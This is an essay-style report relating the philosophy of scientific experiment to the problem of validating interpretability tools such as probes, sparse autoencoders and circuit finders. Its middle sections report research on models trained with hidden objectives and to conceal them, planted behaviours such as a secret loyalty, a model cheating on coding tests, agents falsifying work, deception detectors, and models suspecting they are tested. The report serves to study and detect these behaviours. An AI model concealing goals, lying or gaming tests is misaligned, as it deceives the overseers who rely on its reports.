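Ruling out some explanations makes the remaining ones more probable. Suppose that ring discharges, lightning and a transmission fault each have a probability of 0.3, with 0.1 left for anything else. Ruling out lightning and the fault raises the probability of ring discharges to 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. It would rise to 1, as Sherlock Holmes's reasoning requires, only if nothing else could have caused the bursts. The calculation also assumes that lightning and the fault were ruled out correctly.

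In *Experimental results* (1990), Franklin took the probabilities to be subjective, reflecting scientists' judgments. The philosopher Deborah Mayo thought this was the wrong basis for a philosophy of experiment. In *The New Experimentalism and the Bayesian Way* (1996), she objected that scientists mostly finish their work without giving any hypothesis a probability. She also thought that Bayesian philosophers start too late, after the data have been collected, and so reconstruct a scientist's conclusion without explaining how to get reliable data.

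Mayo proposed an "argument from error". We learn that an error is absent when a procedure that would very probably have detected it gives the results we would expect without it. Her argument relies on how well the check detects errors, here the hydrogen check's 80% chance of exposing a faulty spectrometer. It doesn't need the figure of 0.6, which describes the physicist's opinion. On Mayo's reading, Hacking's argument from coincidence works the same way, because comparing the two microscopes would almost certainly have shown that the dots were artifacts if they had been.

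For most laboratory purposes the two views lead to similar advice, since both depend on how often a faulty instrument would pass. They differ over surprising claims. Suppose a test always detects a certain effect when it is real and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when it is not. If the effect had a probability of one in a thousand beforehand, a positive result raises it only to about 9%. Franklin and Howson's approach explains why physicists would then want more evidence. Mayo's approach measures how well the test probed for error and leaves out how unlikely the effect was beforehand. But a Bayesian has to defend the figure of one in a thousand, and people who disagree about it may disagree about the result.

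On either view the strategies are fallible. Franklin says that they give good reasons for belief but no guarantee, and that no single strategy or fixed combination would guarantee a result. He doesn't regard the list as complete or as a set of rules, and he expects physicists to use as many of the strategies as they conveniently can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* calls a result "valid" if someone has argued for it in the correct way, using strategies like these, so a valid result can be false. This is an odd use of the word, but it fits the ring discharges, which scientists defended by a recognised method and later gave up.

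### Morpurgo's search for free quarks

The sociologists Harry Collins and Andrew Pickering doubted that such arguments explain why scientists accept results. Collins studied Joseph Weber's disputed detection of gravitational waves, and Pickering's favourite case was the search for free quarks. Quarks make up protons and neutrons and have charges of one third or two thirds of e, the size of the electron's charge. A grain of matter with a single quark stuck in it would therefore have a fractional charge.

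Giacomo Morpurgo's group in Genoa had been looking for such grains since 1965. *The Elusive Quark* (Europhysics News, 1977) explains that Millikan's method could examine only about 10⁻¹¹ grams of matter at a time, because the electric field had to hold up the drop as well as measure its charge. Morpurgo levitated grains of graphite magnetically and used the electric field only to measure their charge. This let him test grains a hundred times heavier, and he gained another factor of a hundred by alternating the field in time with the grain's natural oscillation.

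In Pickering's account, Morpurgo at first found charges spread over a continuous range. He then moved the metal plates that produced the field further apart, and found only whole multiples of e. His original calculations had implied that the plates should be close together, so he revised them and concluded that the plates should be far apart. He reported that he had found no free quarks. Pickering (1987), in *Against Correspondence*, saw Morpurgo as bringing three things into agreement: the apparatus, the theory of how it worked, and the theory of what it was measuring. Pickering regarded this mutual support as the defining characteristic of a successful experiment.

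If Morpurgo could adjust all three, his argument looks circular. The theory of the apparatus justified the wide plates, and the theory was acceptable because it led to results that fitted one of the accepted views of charge. Pickering (2012), in *The Robustness of Science and the Dance of Agency*, acknowledges the problem and withdraws his earlier description of the three elements as "plastic". Scientists can rearrange an apparatus or change an assumption as they like, but they then have to find out what the apparatus does and where the calculation leads. Morpurgo could not simply decide that the three elements would fit together, and they might not have.

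Franklin replied that Pickering had overemphasised theory. Physicists had known since Millikan that fractional charges, if they exist, are very rare compared with whole ones. An apparatus that failed to find whole charges was therefore not measuring charge accurately, whatever Morpurgo thought about quarks. Physicists could use it to look for something new only after it had passed this check, which is the same kind as trying a spectrometer on hydrogen.

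This reply depends on what the early readings were. A continuous range of readings fits neither theory, so everyone would conclude that the instrument was faulty. But in his 2012 account, Pickering writes that an early arrangement gave evidence for free quarks. If Morpurgo had found clean thirds and then adjusted the plates until they disappeared, people could have suspected him of tuning the apparatus to get the answer he preferred.

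There was also a physical reason to move the plates. According to Europhysics News, stray static fields from the plates can imitate a fractional charge, and changing the distance between the plates is the only way to check for them. Moving the plates changes the effect of the stray fields without changing the charge on the grain. Morpurgo could therefore intervene on his instrument, even though he couldn't put a quark into a grain.

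The group needed another such check when it changed from graphite to steel spheres. A sphere might show a charge of exactly zero, hang in the apparatus overnight, and show about a third of e the next morning, although its charge had not changed. The physicists suspected that small rotations of the sphere caused the change in the reading, so they switched to cylinders and spun them. They tested five cylinders and found no fractional charge larger than 0.1 e.

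Meanwhile William Fairbank's group at Stanford, whose experiment had inspired Hacking's remark about spraying electrons, was reporting fractional charges on niobium spheres. The group kept its plates a fixed distance apart and did not spin its spheres. Pickering thought that Morpurgo and Fairbank had each reached a stable arrangement, and that such differences arise "without any special causes behind them". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that the two could not both be right about whether fractional charges exist. There now seems to have been a special cause. The Particle Data Group's *Free Quark Searches* (2025) lists later searches with levitated niobium that found no fractional charges, and notes that in 1988 Fairbank's own group reported a subtle magnetic effect that could explain the ones it had seen.

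Franklin therefore better explains why physicists were right to trust the Genoa result. But Pickering is right that Morpurgo looked for a fault because his readings were strange, and the list of strategies leaves this out. If whole charges had appeared on the first day, Morpurgo would have had less reason to move the plates, even if some other fault in the apparatus was hiding a real fractional charge.

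### What the strategies would require of a tool for reading networks

Franklin wrote about physics, and applying his list to neural networks is this report's own comparison.

- To reproduce a known phenomenon, a probe, an SAE or a circuit analysis would have to give the right answer on a network whose workings someone already knows.
- A researcher who wanted to reproduce a known artifact would build an irrelevant pattern into the texts, such as extra length in every text about France, and check that the tool picks it up.
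- Eliminating rivals means listing what else could have produced a latent or a circuit, including the choice of texts and the tool's own training, and showing that none of these did.
- An argument from the results themselves needs readings that fit together in a way that a faulty tool would be unlikely to produce, as when the steps of a calculation appear in the right order.
- For agreement with a theory of the phenomenon to count, an independently supported theory of what the network computes would have to predict a reading precisely enough to be wrong.
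- Relying on a theory of the apparatus would take a tested explanation of why the tool's output should correspond to what the network represents, and of where it should fail.
- A sound statistical argument would take account of every latent, layer and prompt that the researcher searched, as well as the ones that gave a striking result.

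## How can an instrument be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

To calibrate an instrument, someone has to know the right answer in at least one case. Physicists know the spectrum of hydrogen, and Morpurgo knew that almost all charges are whole. But an instrument built to find something new may have no such case. Harry Collins argued that scientists are then caught in a circle, which he called the experimenters' regress. If two instruments disagree, scientists need to know which result is correct to tell which instrument is good, but they need a good instrument to tell which result is correct.

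### Weber's gravitational waves

Collins's main example is the dispute over Joseph Weber, an American physicist who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. Weber used large aluminium bars, which a passing wave should make vibrate very slightly, and looked for moments when two distant bars vibrated together. Six other experiments found no waves. To judge whether Weber's detector or his critics' detectors were the good ones, physicists had to know whether strong waves were reaching the Earth, and nobody had a separate way to find out. Collins also denied that the six experiments counted as replications of Weber's. In his view, physicists escaped the circle by negotiation, and their careers, interests and plans for future work settled the outcome.

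Franklin replied that the physicists had good reasons, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to side with the critics. The critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They preferred a linear algorithm to Weber's nonlinear one, but they tried his on their own data and still found nothing. They also injected sound pulses of known energy into their detectors. Their own procedure detected the pulses, but Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his algorithm.

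Collins objected that an injected pulse is a substitute, and a fair test only if real gravitational waves affect a bar in much the same way. Perhaps real waves last longer, and Weber's algorithm is better at finding long signals and worse at finding short ones. Collins is right that passing the test shows only that a detector can detect pulses like the injected ones. But physicists can check particular ways in which the two might differ, and the critics did search explicitly for longer pulses. Anyone who still defended Weber would have to name another difference and explain why only his procedure was sensitive to it.

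Some of the evidence against Weber did not depend on a substitute. He once reported that two detectors had registered signals at the same moment, but the recordings were made four hours apart. We can tell that this was not a gravitational wave without knowing what one looks like. His program also contained an error that generated false coincidences. Both mistakes undermine his result because they show that his procedure could report waves when there were none. The critics still needed the pulses to show that their own detectors would have found real waves.

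### How thermometers improved

The philosopher Hasok Chang described a similar circle in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, we need to measure its temperature with a thermometer we already trust. Thermometry improved anyway. People began with their own sense of hot and cold. They came to trust thermoscopes, simple tubes in which a fluid moved as things got hotter, because these mostly agreed with that sense. A thermoscope could put things in order of temperature but gave no numbers. It was also more consistent than the senses. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermoscope gives the same reading both times, so people began to use thermoscopes to correct their senses. Later investigators added fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, and used them to make a numerical scale. Chang calls this process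 epistemic iteration. People use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when they contained air at different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers. His test can only rule a type out, because all air thermometers might share the same error.

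Hacking later worried that this sort of mutual adjustment could be the only reason a science was stable. In 1992 he listed the things that laboratory scientists can adjust, including their theories, apparatus and ways of analysing data. He argued that a laboratory science becomes stable when its theories and equipment "match each other and are mutually self-vindicating". He did not think that even successful applications outside the laboratory would show such a science to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the parts can't always be made to fit, because a result that has passed many checks sometimes contradicts the accepted theory. Regnault's test could have gone either way, and it went against the familiar mercury thermometer. Likewise, a known answer about a neural network is useful for testing a tool if the tool could fail to find it.

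### Networks that run a known program

Researchers can build a network from a known design, much as Hacking's manufacturer made a grid from a drawing. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. One program in the paper computes what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one component writes 1 at each x and 0 at every other letter, and a later component averages these numbers. A circuit analysis of this network should find those two components and no others.

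Compiled networks are poor stand-ins for trained ones, though, because most of their weights and activations are zero and each variable has its own dimension. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to carry out known programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network, then patched the step and the component in the same way and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's. In networks trained only this way, components with no assigned step still affected the output, so they also patched those components and penalised any change in the output. The finished networks' weights looked much more like those of ordinary trained networks than compiled networks' weights do.

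The benchmark contains 86 networks, and Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare automatic circuit finders. ACDC, which patches connections and keeps the ones that matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons, which relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients (the rate at which the output responds to tiny changes), did badly. But the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until they passed every patching test, so the way they made the networks may have caused the method to fail.

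The known answer is also less certain than it seems. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of patching them, components outside the circuit mattered too. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. A small version of Collins's circle returns here, because the circuits were checked by patching and the method that recovered them best, or as well as any, also uses patching.

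Each of these networks is tiny and performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the benchmark is most useful for exposing bad methods, since a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on a large language model. This is reasonable unless the simple networks put the method at a disadvantage that a large model wouldn't, and their small gradients may do so.

### A reference dictionary

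Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, avoided planting anything. They studied GPT-2, which had learned in the ordinary way, on the task with Mary and John. They described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and the order in which the names first appear. They then modelled the activations of each component in the circuit as a sum:

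activations ≈ average + v(recipient) + v(repeated name) + v(order)

To get v(Mary) for the recipient, they averaged the activations over all sentences where Mary is the recipient and subtracted the overall average. A dictionary of such vectors is called supervised because people chose the attributes and labelled the sentences. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, a researcher subtracts v(Mary) and adds v(Anna). Researchers can compare this edit with the right result, which they get by running the model on a sentence that really has Anna in it and patching in those activations. The two methods led to the same answer more than 80% of the time.

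SAEs did worse by this standard. Those trained only on sentences of this kind could be used to change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient, but this required altering more latents. SAEs trained on general web text often required 32 or more changes for a clear effect. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones may be possible.

The reference also showed that, in one component, the recipient's name and the repeated name affected the answer by about the same amount. Yet the SAEs found latents for many recipients but for few of the repeated names. The recipients' vectors were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, latents for the repeated names began to appear. Without the reference, a researcher might have concluded that this component did not represent the repeated name.

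GPT-2 learned the task by itself, so the test doesn't depend on results transferring from a planted case. The weakness is that people chose the attributes. A dictionary that divided the same information differently might be just as good but receive worse labels. Makelov and colleagues reduced this problem by letting an algorithm choose whichever latents moved the activations closest to the target, regardless of their labels. They also tested the supervised dictionary before using it to judge SAEs, and found no better set of attributes. This is closer to Chang's account of thermometry than to Hacking's grid, because the dictionary is a provisional standard that a better one could replace. But the method requires researchers to know which attributes matter, and they don't know this for most of what a language model does.

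### Finding a planted secret

In September 2010 a few people working on the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors secretly added a false signal. Their colleagues analysed it for months and drafted a paper before they learned that the signal was false. Interpretability researchers run a similar test when they train a language model to have a hidden objective or habit and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

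In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used the model trained on invented documents that was later used to test natural language autoencoders. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the documents discussed a fictitious Oxford paper listing 52 preferences of the systems that score models' answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. Three of the four human teams that audited the model found the hidden objective. Automated auditors later succeeded with an SAE whose training texts included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The SAE may therefore have been an elaborate way of searching the training data. If a model picked up the same objective from ordinary training, there might be no such document to find.

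*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) produced many more cases by planting 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, the researchers trained one model on conversations that demonstrated it and another on documents that described it. They then made two versions of each model, using a different method to train each version not to confess, which gave 56 models. An automated investigator could chat with a model, usually with the help of one extra tool, and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and did not read any activations.

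Tools that read or change activations helped in some models and hurt in others. In models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models given the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs helped little overall, but in one case they raised the investigator's success at discovering a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8. In another, SAE latents pointed to the format of programming tests, a good clue that the model was cheating on them, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed it. An audit can therefore fail because of the investigator rather than the tool.

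These differences might arise because some training methods make the behaviour stronger, and so easier to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small language models, using seven training methods for each. To control for strength, they adjusted the training until every version showed its quirk about equally often. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' success still varied widely between versions with the same quirk. On average, the oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models, and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it only by imitating the trained models' answers.

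One of the seven methods mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, to imitate how a habit might arise naturally. The oracles succeeded only 10.8% of the time on these models. This is the most direct evidence that tools do better on planted cases than they would on natural ones, although it comes from small models and harmless quirks. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data usually used to plant quirks are stylistically odd and leave a mark in the activations, in which case a tool may be detecting that mark rather than the quirk itself.

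Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. They re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' project with the logit lens, which applies a network's last step to an earlier layer to get word predictions from it. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Planting can therefore both raise and lower a tool's score, and without knowing which effect is larger, we can't correct the score on planted cases to predict how the tool would do on natural ones.

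Regnault would have been troubled by an instrument whose readings depended on how the specimen was made. But his test assumed that the thermometers were all measuring the same temperature. Two models that favour Italian food equally often may do so through different internal mechanisms, and one may really be harder to read. The variation is therefore a clearer reason to avoid quoting a single success rate for a tool than to doubt the tool.

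### Lie detectors

Someone who plants a quirk knows what she planted. Lies are harder to identify, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that they do not yet have such examples.

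The usual substitute is to tell the model to lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), most deception probes learn from pairs in which the same statement appears once after an honest instruction and once after a deceptive one. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential probe of this kind in 2025. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on types of deception absent from its training. The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive reply a higher value than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

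A probe with a high AUROC can still have a high error rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detected falsified work by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the alarm was set to go off on 2% of innocent turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to 1%. If a probe catches 57% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest replies, and 10 replies in 10,000 are lies, it will catch about 6 lies and flag about 200 honest replies, so 97% of its alarms will be false. The probe in *AgentDecept* also read the activations of a model that was replaying what another model, Gemini, had done. It could detect that a record looked like falsification, but it had no access to Gemini's activations.

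An older objection is that such probes may detect something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined two earlier methods for reading from activations whether a model takes a statement to be true. Probes that did well on ordinary statements often failed on negated ones. A probe might classify "Paris is in France" correctly but get "Paris is not in France" wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that truth correlates with other properties, such as being widely believed or being the sort of thing that people write. If these properties coincide with truth in the training examples, the probe could learn one of them instead. The objection doesn't assume that language models lack beliefs, which Levinstein and Herrmann consider an open question.

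*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that two properties can coincide completely in a probe's training data. When a model answers yes-or-no questions honestly, the true answer is also the answer it was instructed to give, so a probe trained on these cases may learn either. When the model is instructed to lie, the two answers are opposite, and a probe that has learned the instructed answer will be wrong every time. In such a test, probes trained only on honest contexts scored close to zero at the final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 at the same layer. The final layer therefore contained information about truth that the first set of probes had not learned to find.

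A better choice of examples can therefore fix a known confusion. It is harder to tell whether a probe trained on instructed lies would detect a lie a model tells for its own reasons. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies, provides a partial test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that in some of the benchmark's data, a reply counts as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. Another part uses questions about hazardous knowledge, and whether a reply counts as a lie there depends on what the model knows. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that a probe trained on instruction pairs missed the lies in this part, as did a probe applied after asking the model whether its last response was deceptive. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected them.

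Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, came closer to testing lie detectors on lies that no prompt had requested. He trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, and confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In a separate test on 31 models that were prompted to lie, all four of his detectors did better as the models became more capable. On the models with hidden beliefs, the detectors that used activations or word probabilities did much worse. Only a language model that read the chain of thought still did well, with an average accuracy of 82% over lies and honest replies. But Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were readable in the chain of thought, which he acknowledges partly explains the result. As with InterpBench, the test favoured an instrument that resembled the one used to confirm the answers.

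The beliefs in Cooney's tests were still planted, so his results don't show how well the probes would detect a lie that arose in ordinary training. But the probes' success on instructed lies did not carry over even to this other artificial case, and he concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Readings that move in the right direction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their natural language autoencoders could detect when Claude suspects that it is being tested. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so they varied things that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the readings changed to match. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested the suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. They suggested it in only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both of those were conversations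 about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the readings, and steering it away lowered them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the readings tend to move in the right direction. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that Claude thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. The autoencoder is therefore more like a thermoscope than a thermometer. Like a thermoscope, it can be compared with a cruder standard, in this case what the model writes. On one evaluation, which tempts the model to commit blackmail, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected suspicion. The researchers had taken readings at only 50 words or word fragments in each long response and apparently missed the relevant passage, so here the cruder standard corrected the newer instrument. To turn the readings into a scale, they would need an equivalent of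 the boiling point of water, a prompt for which people could agree, without relying on the autoencoder, how strongly Claude suspects a test.

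## Is there a tested theory of why these tools work?

Microscopists kept trusting their instruments after Abbe introduced a new theory of the microscope in 1873, so Hacking concluded that such trust need not rest on a theory of the instrument. But Abbe's theory also let people calculate what a microscope could not show, which they had not learned from experience alone.

### What Abbe's theory added

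Abbe wanted to know how close together two things can be before a microscope blurs them into one. He studied the fine parallel lines on diatoms, tiny sea organisms, and then artificial gratings, whose lines are more regular. When light meets such lines, some goes straight through and the rest bends away in separate sets of rays. Abbe realised that to show the lines, the lens has to collect the straight light and at least the first set of bent rays. If it collects only the straight light, the image is evenly bright and no amount of magnification will reveal the lines.

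For lines a distance d apart, lit from directly behind with light of wavelength λ, the first bent rays leave at an angle θ given by

sin θ = λ / d

Suppose a lens accepts rays up to 64 degrees, whose sine is 0.9. With green light of 550 nanometres, it can show lines that are at least 611 nanometres apart, so lines 500 nanometres apart are invisible. Oil between the specimen and the lens shortens the wavelength by a factor of about 1.5, which lowers the limit to about 407 nanometres and makes the lines visible.

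Before Abbe, when a surface looked smooth under the microscope, a microscopist could not tell whether it was smooth or had lines too fine for the lens. Abbe's theory also predicts that if something blocks the first set of bent rays but lets in the second, the image will show twice as many lines as the specimen has.

Many microscopists worked without Abbe's theory for a long time. Hacking reports that in 1910 the best English microscopes, whose makers relied mostly on experience, were still at least as good as those from Abbe's firm, Zeiss. As late as 1941, a standard American textbook expressed doubt that Abbe's experiments applied to ordinary use. Microscopists could work without the theory because they had other checks, such as stains, injections and microscopes of different kinds. Interpretability researchers have fewer independent checks, so they have a greater need for a theory that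 predicts where their tools will fail.

### Features as directions

The main theory behind probes and SAEs is the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims. The first is that a network represents every feature along a single line in the space of activations. The second is that each activation list is a sum of a few such features. An SAE relies on both claims, while a linear probe relies at most on the first, and only for the property it is meant to read.

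The superposition hypothesis adds that there are more features than dimensions. Suppose that a network has two activations and three features, whose directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature by using the numbers in its direction as the weights of a linear probe and setting any negative output to zero.

- If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). The totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct.
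- If the first two features are active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature appears at half its strength.
- If all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that activate any feature activate more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, the figure is 57%. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions, with much less interference than in the three-feature case.

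There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. Engels and colleagues cite studies that found directions for the truth of a statement, latitude and longitude, people's birth years and positions on an Othello board. The evidence for superposition, the idea that features outnumber dimensions, is less direct. Superposition would explain why single units respond to several unrelated things, but so would the simpler possibility that features don't line up with individual units. If two features lie along the diagonals of a two-dimensional space, for example, both units respond to both features, even though there is a dimension for each.

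### Circles and curves

The hypothesis also has exceptions. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger language model. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In both models the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as in the network imagined earlier, and so did the months of the year.

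A circle needs two dimensions, but a two-dimensional pattern may be only two separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore called a feature irreducible if it cannot be split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as breeds of dog might be. Real data never satisfy this definition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each group came. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on this measure.

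They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29. When the researchers moved an early layer's activations to another day's place on the circle, the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced all of that layer's activations at the word for the day. GPT-2 has the circle too but got only 8 right, so a network may have a geometric arrangement without being able to calculate with it.

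In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe predicted this number almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to describe well. So a linear probe can predict the count accurately even though the model does not represent it along a straight line. Similarly, we can tell from someone's height above the ground how far they have climbed a spiral staircase, though the staircase is not straight.

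The model seems to use the curve's shape. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width, which lets the model detect that the line is nearly full. A probe that returns one number would not reveal this step. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching but made little progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They got further with a sparse dictionary, in which ten latents each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65.

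Both discoveries began with sparse dictionaries, which are built on the assumption that each feature is a single direction. This supports Hacking's point that an instrument can show something real even when the theory behind it is partly wrong.

Researchers can also read too much into a curve. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activations slightly towards Sunday, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and steered the model around it in equal steps from an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Steering at layers near the output gave smoother changes, which may be why earlier work found the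 ring continuous.

The time of day moved activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. When the model had to predict the hour of a train, steering its activations halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally strong push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues do not think the circular arrangement is spurious, but they object to treating the stretches between the days as meaningful, because the researcher's curve-fitting supplies them. They add that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

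### What each SAE design can miss

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically what several SAE designs assume about the network. In an SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty, a latent switches on when the activations are on one side of a flat boundary. If "cold", "warm" and "hot" lie at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, one latent can pick out hot and another, pointing the opposite way, can pick out cold, but no single latent can pick out warm. TopK SAEs can separate concepts that lie at different angles, but they keep the same number of latents, k, for every input, and so assume that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

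Experiments on artificial data bore this out. On a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, the penalty-trained SAE's latents scored at most 0.5 on a measure of how well a latent matches a concept, compared with a perfect 1 on a separable cluster. In another test, with five clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK SAEs accounted for 80% of a cluster's variation only once k exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE whose latents respond to distance from a learned point, and it scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. This SAE also makes an assumption, that concepts are separated by distance, and they do not claim that it is the best design for every purpose.

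*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how five SAE designs handle curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B, such as those for years, colours and temperatures. The SAEs spread each curve over many more latents than the handful that could in principle reconstruct it, if their directions covered the few dimensions in which it lies. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

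Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several known problems with SAEs. Two SAEs may divide the same curve into different pieces, as Paulo and Belrose also suggested. Steering with one latent may push activations off the curve, and a label for one piece cannot describe the whole curve. These explanations are plausible, but people already knew about these failures, and predicting new ones is a harder test of a theory.

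### If the hypothesis were true

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways an SAE can fail to find the features, even if every feature were a direction.

First, an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without learning any of the true features. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and each is a feature. One latent computes 2a₁ + a₂ and the other a₁ + 2a₂. The decoder can recover both activations exactly from these two sums, although each latent responds to both features. A sparsity penalty would discourage this particular solution, but the reconstruction error would be zero and so would not reveal the problem.

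Second, training can get stuck. It improves an SAE by small steps that reduce the error, so it can stop at a spurious minimum, where no small step reduces the error further even though a better solution exists. In Tang and colleagues' example, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together, and the SAE uses only the stronger of its two latents for each input. At the spurious minimum, the first latent adds the two activations and has the decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), while the second is dead, meaning it never activates.

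1. Either feature gives the first latent a value of 1, so the SAE always returns (0.5, 0.5).
2. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, or 1 in total. Giving each latent its own feature would reduce it to 0.
3. If only the decoder changes, it cannot do better, because both features reach it as the same number and (0.5, 0.5) is the best compromise.
4. If only the encoder changes, it cannot do better either, because 1 is already the best value for each feature.
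5. The dead latent does not affect the output, so training leaves it alone.

Tang and colleagues prove that a similar point exists for every way an encoder could divide the features among latents, provided at least one latent takes two or more features. This would help explain why latents so often respond to unrelated things. It does not show that training usually gets stuck, because the general proof covers changes to the encoder and decoder separately, and training changes both at once.

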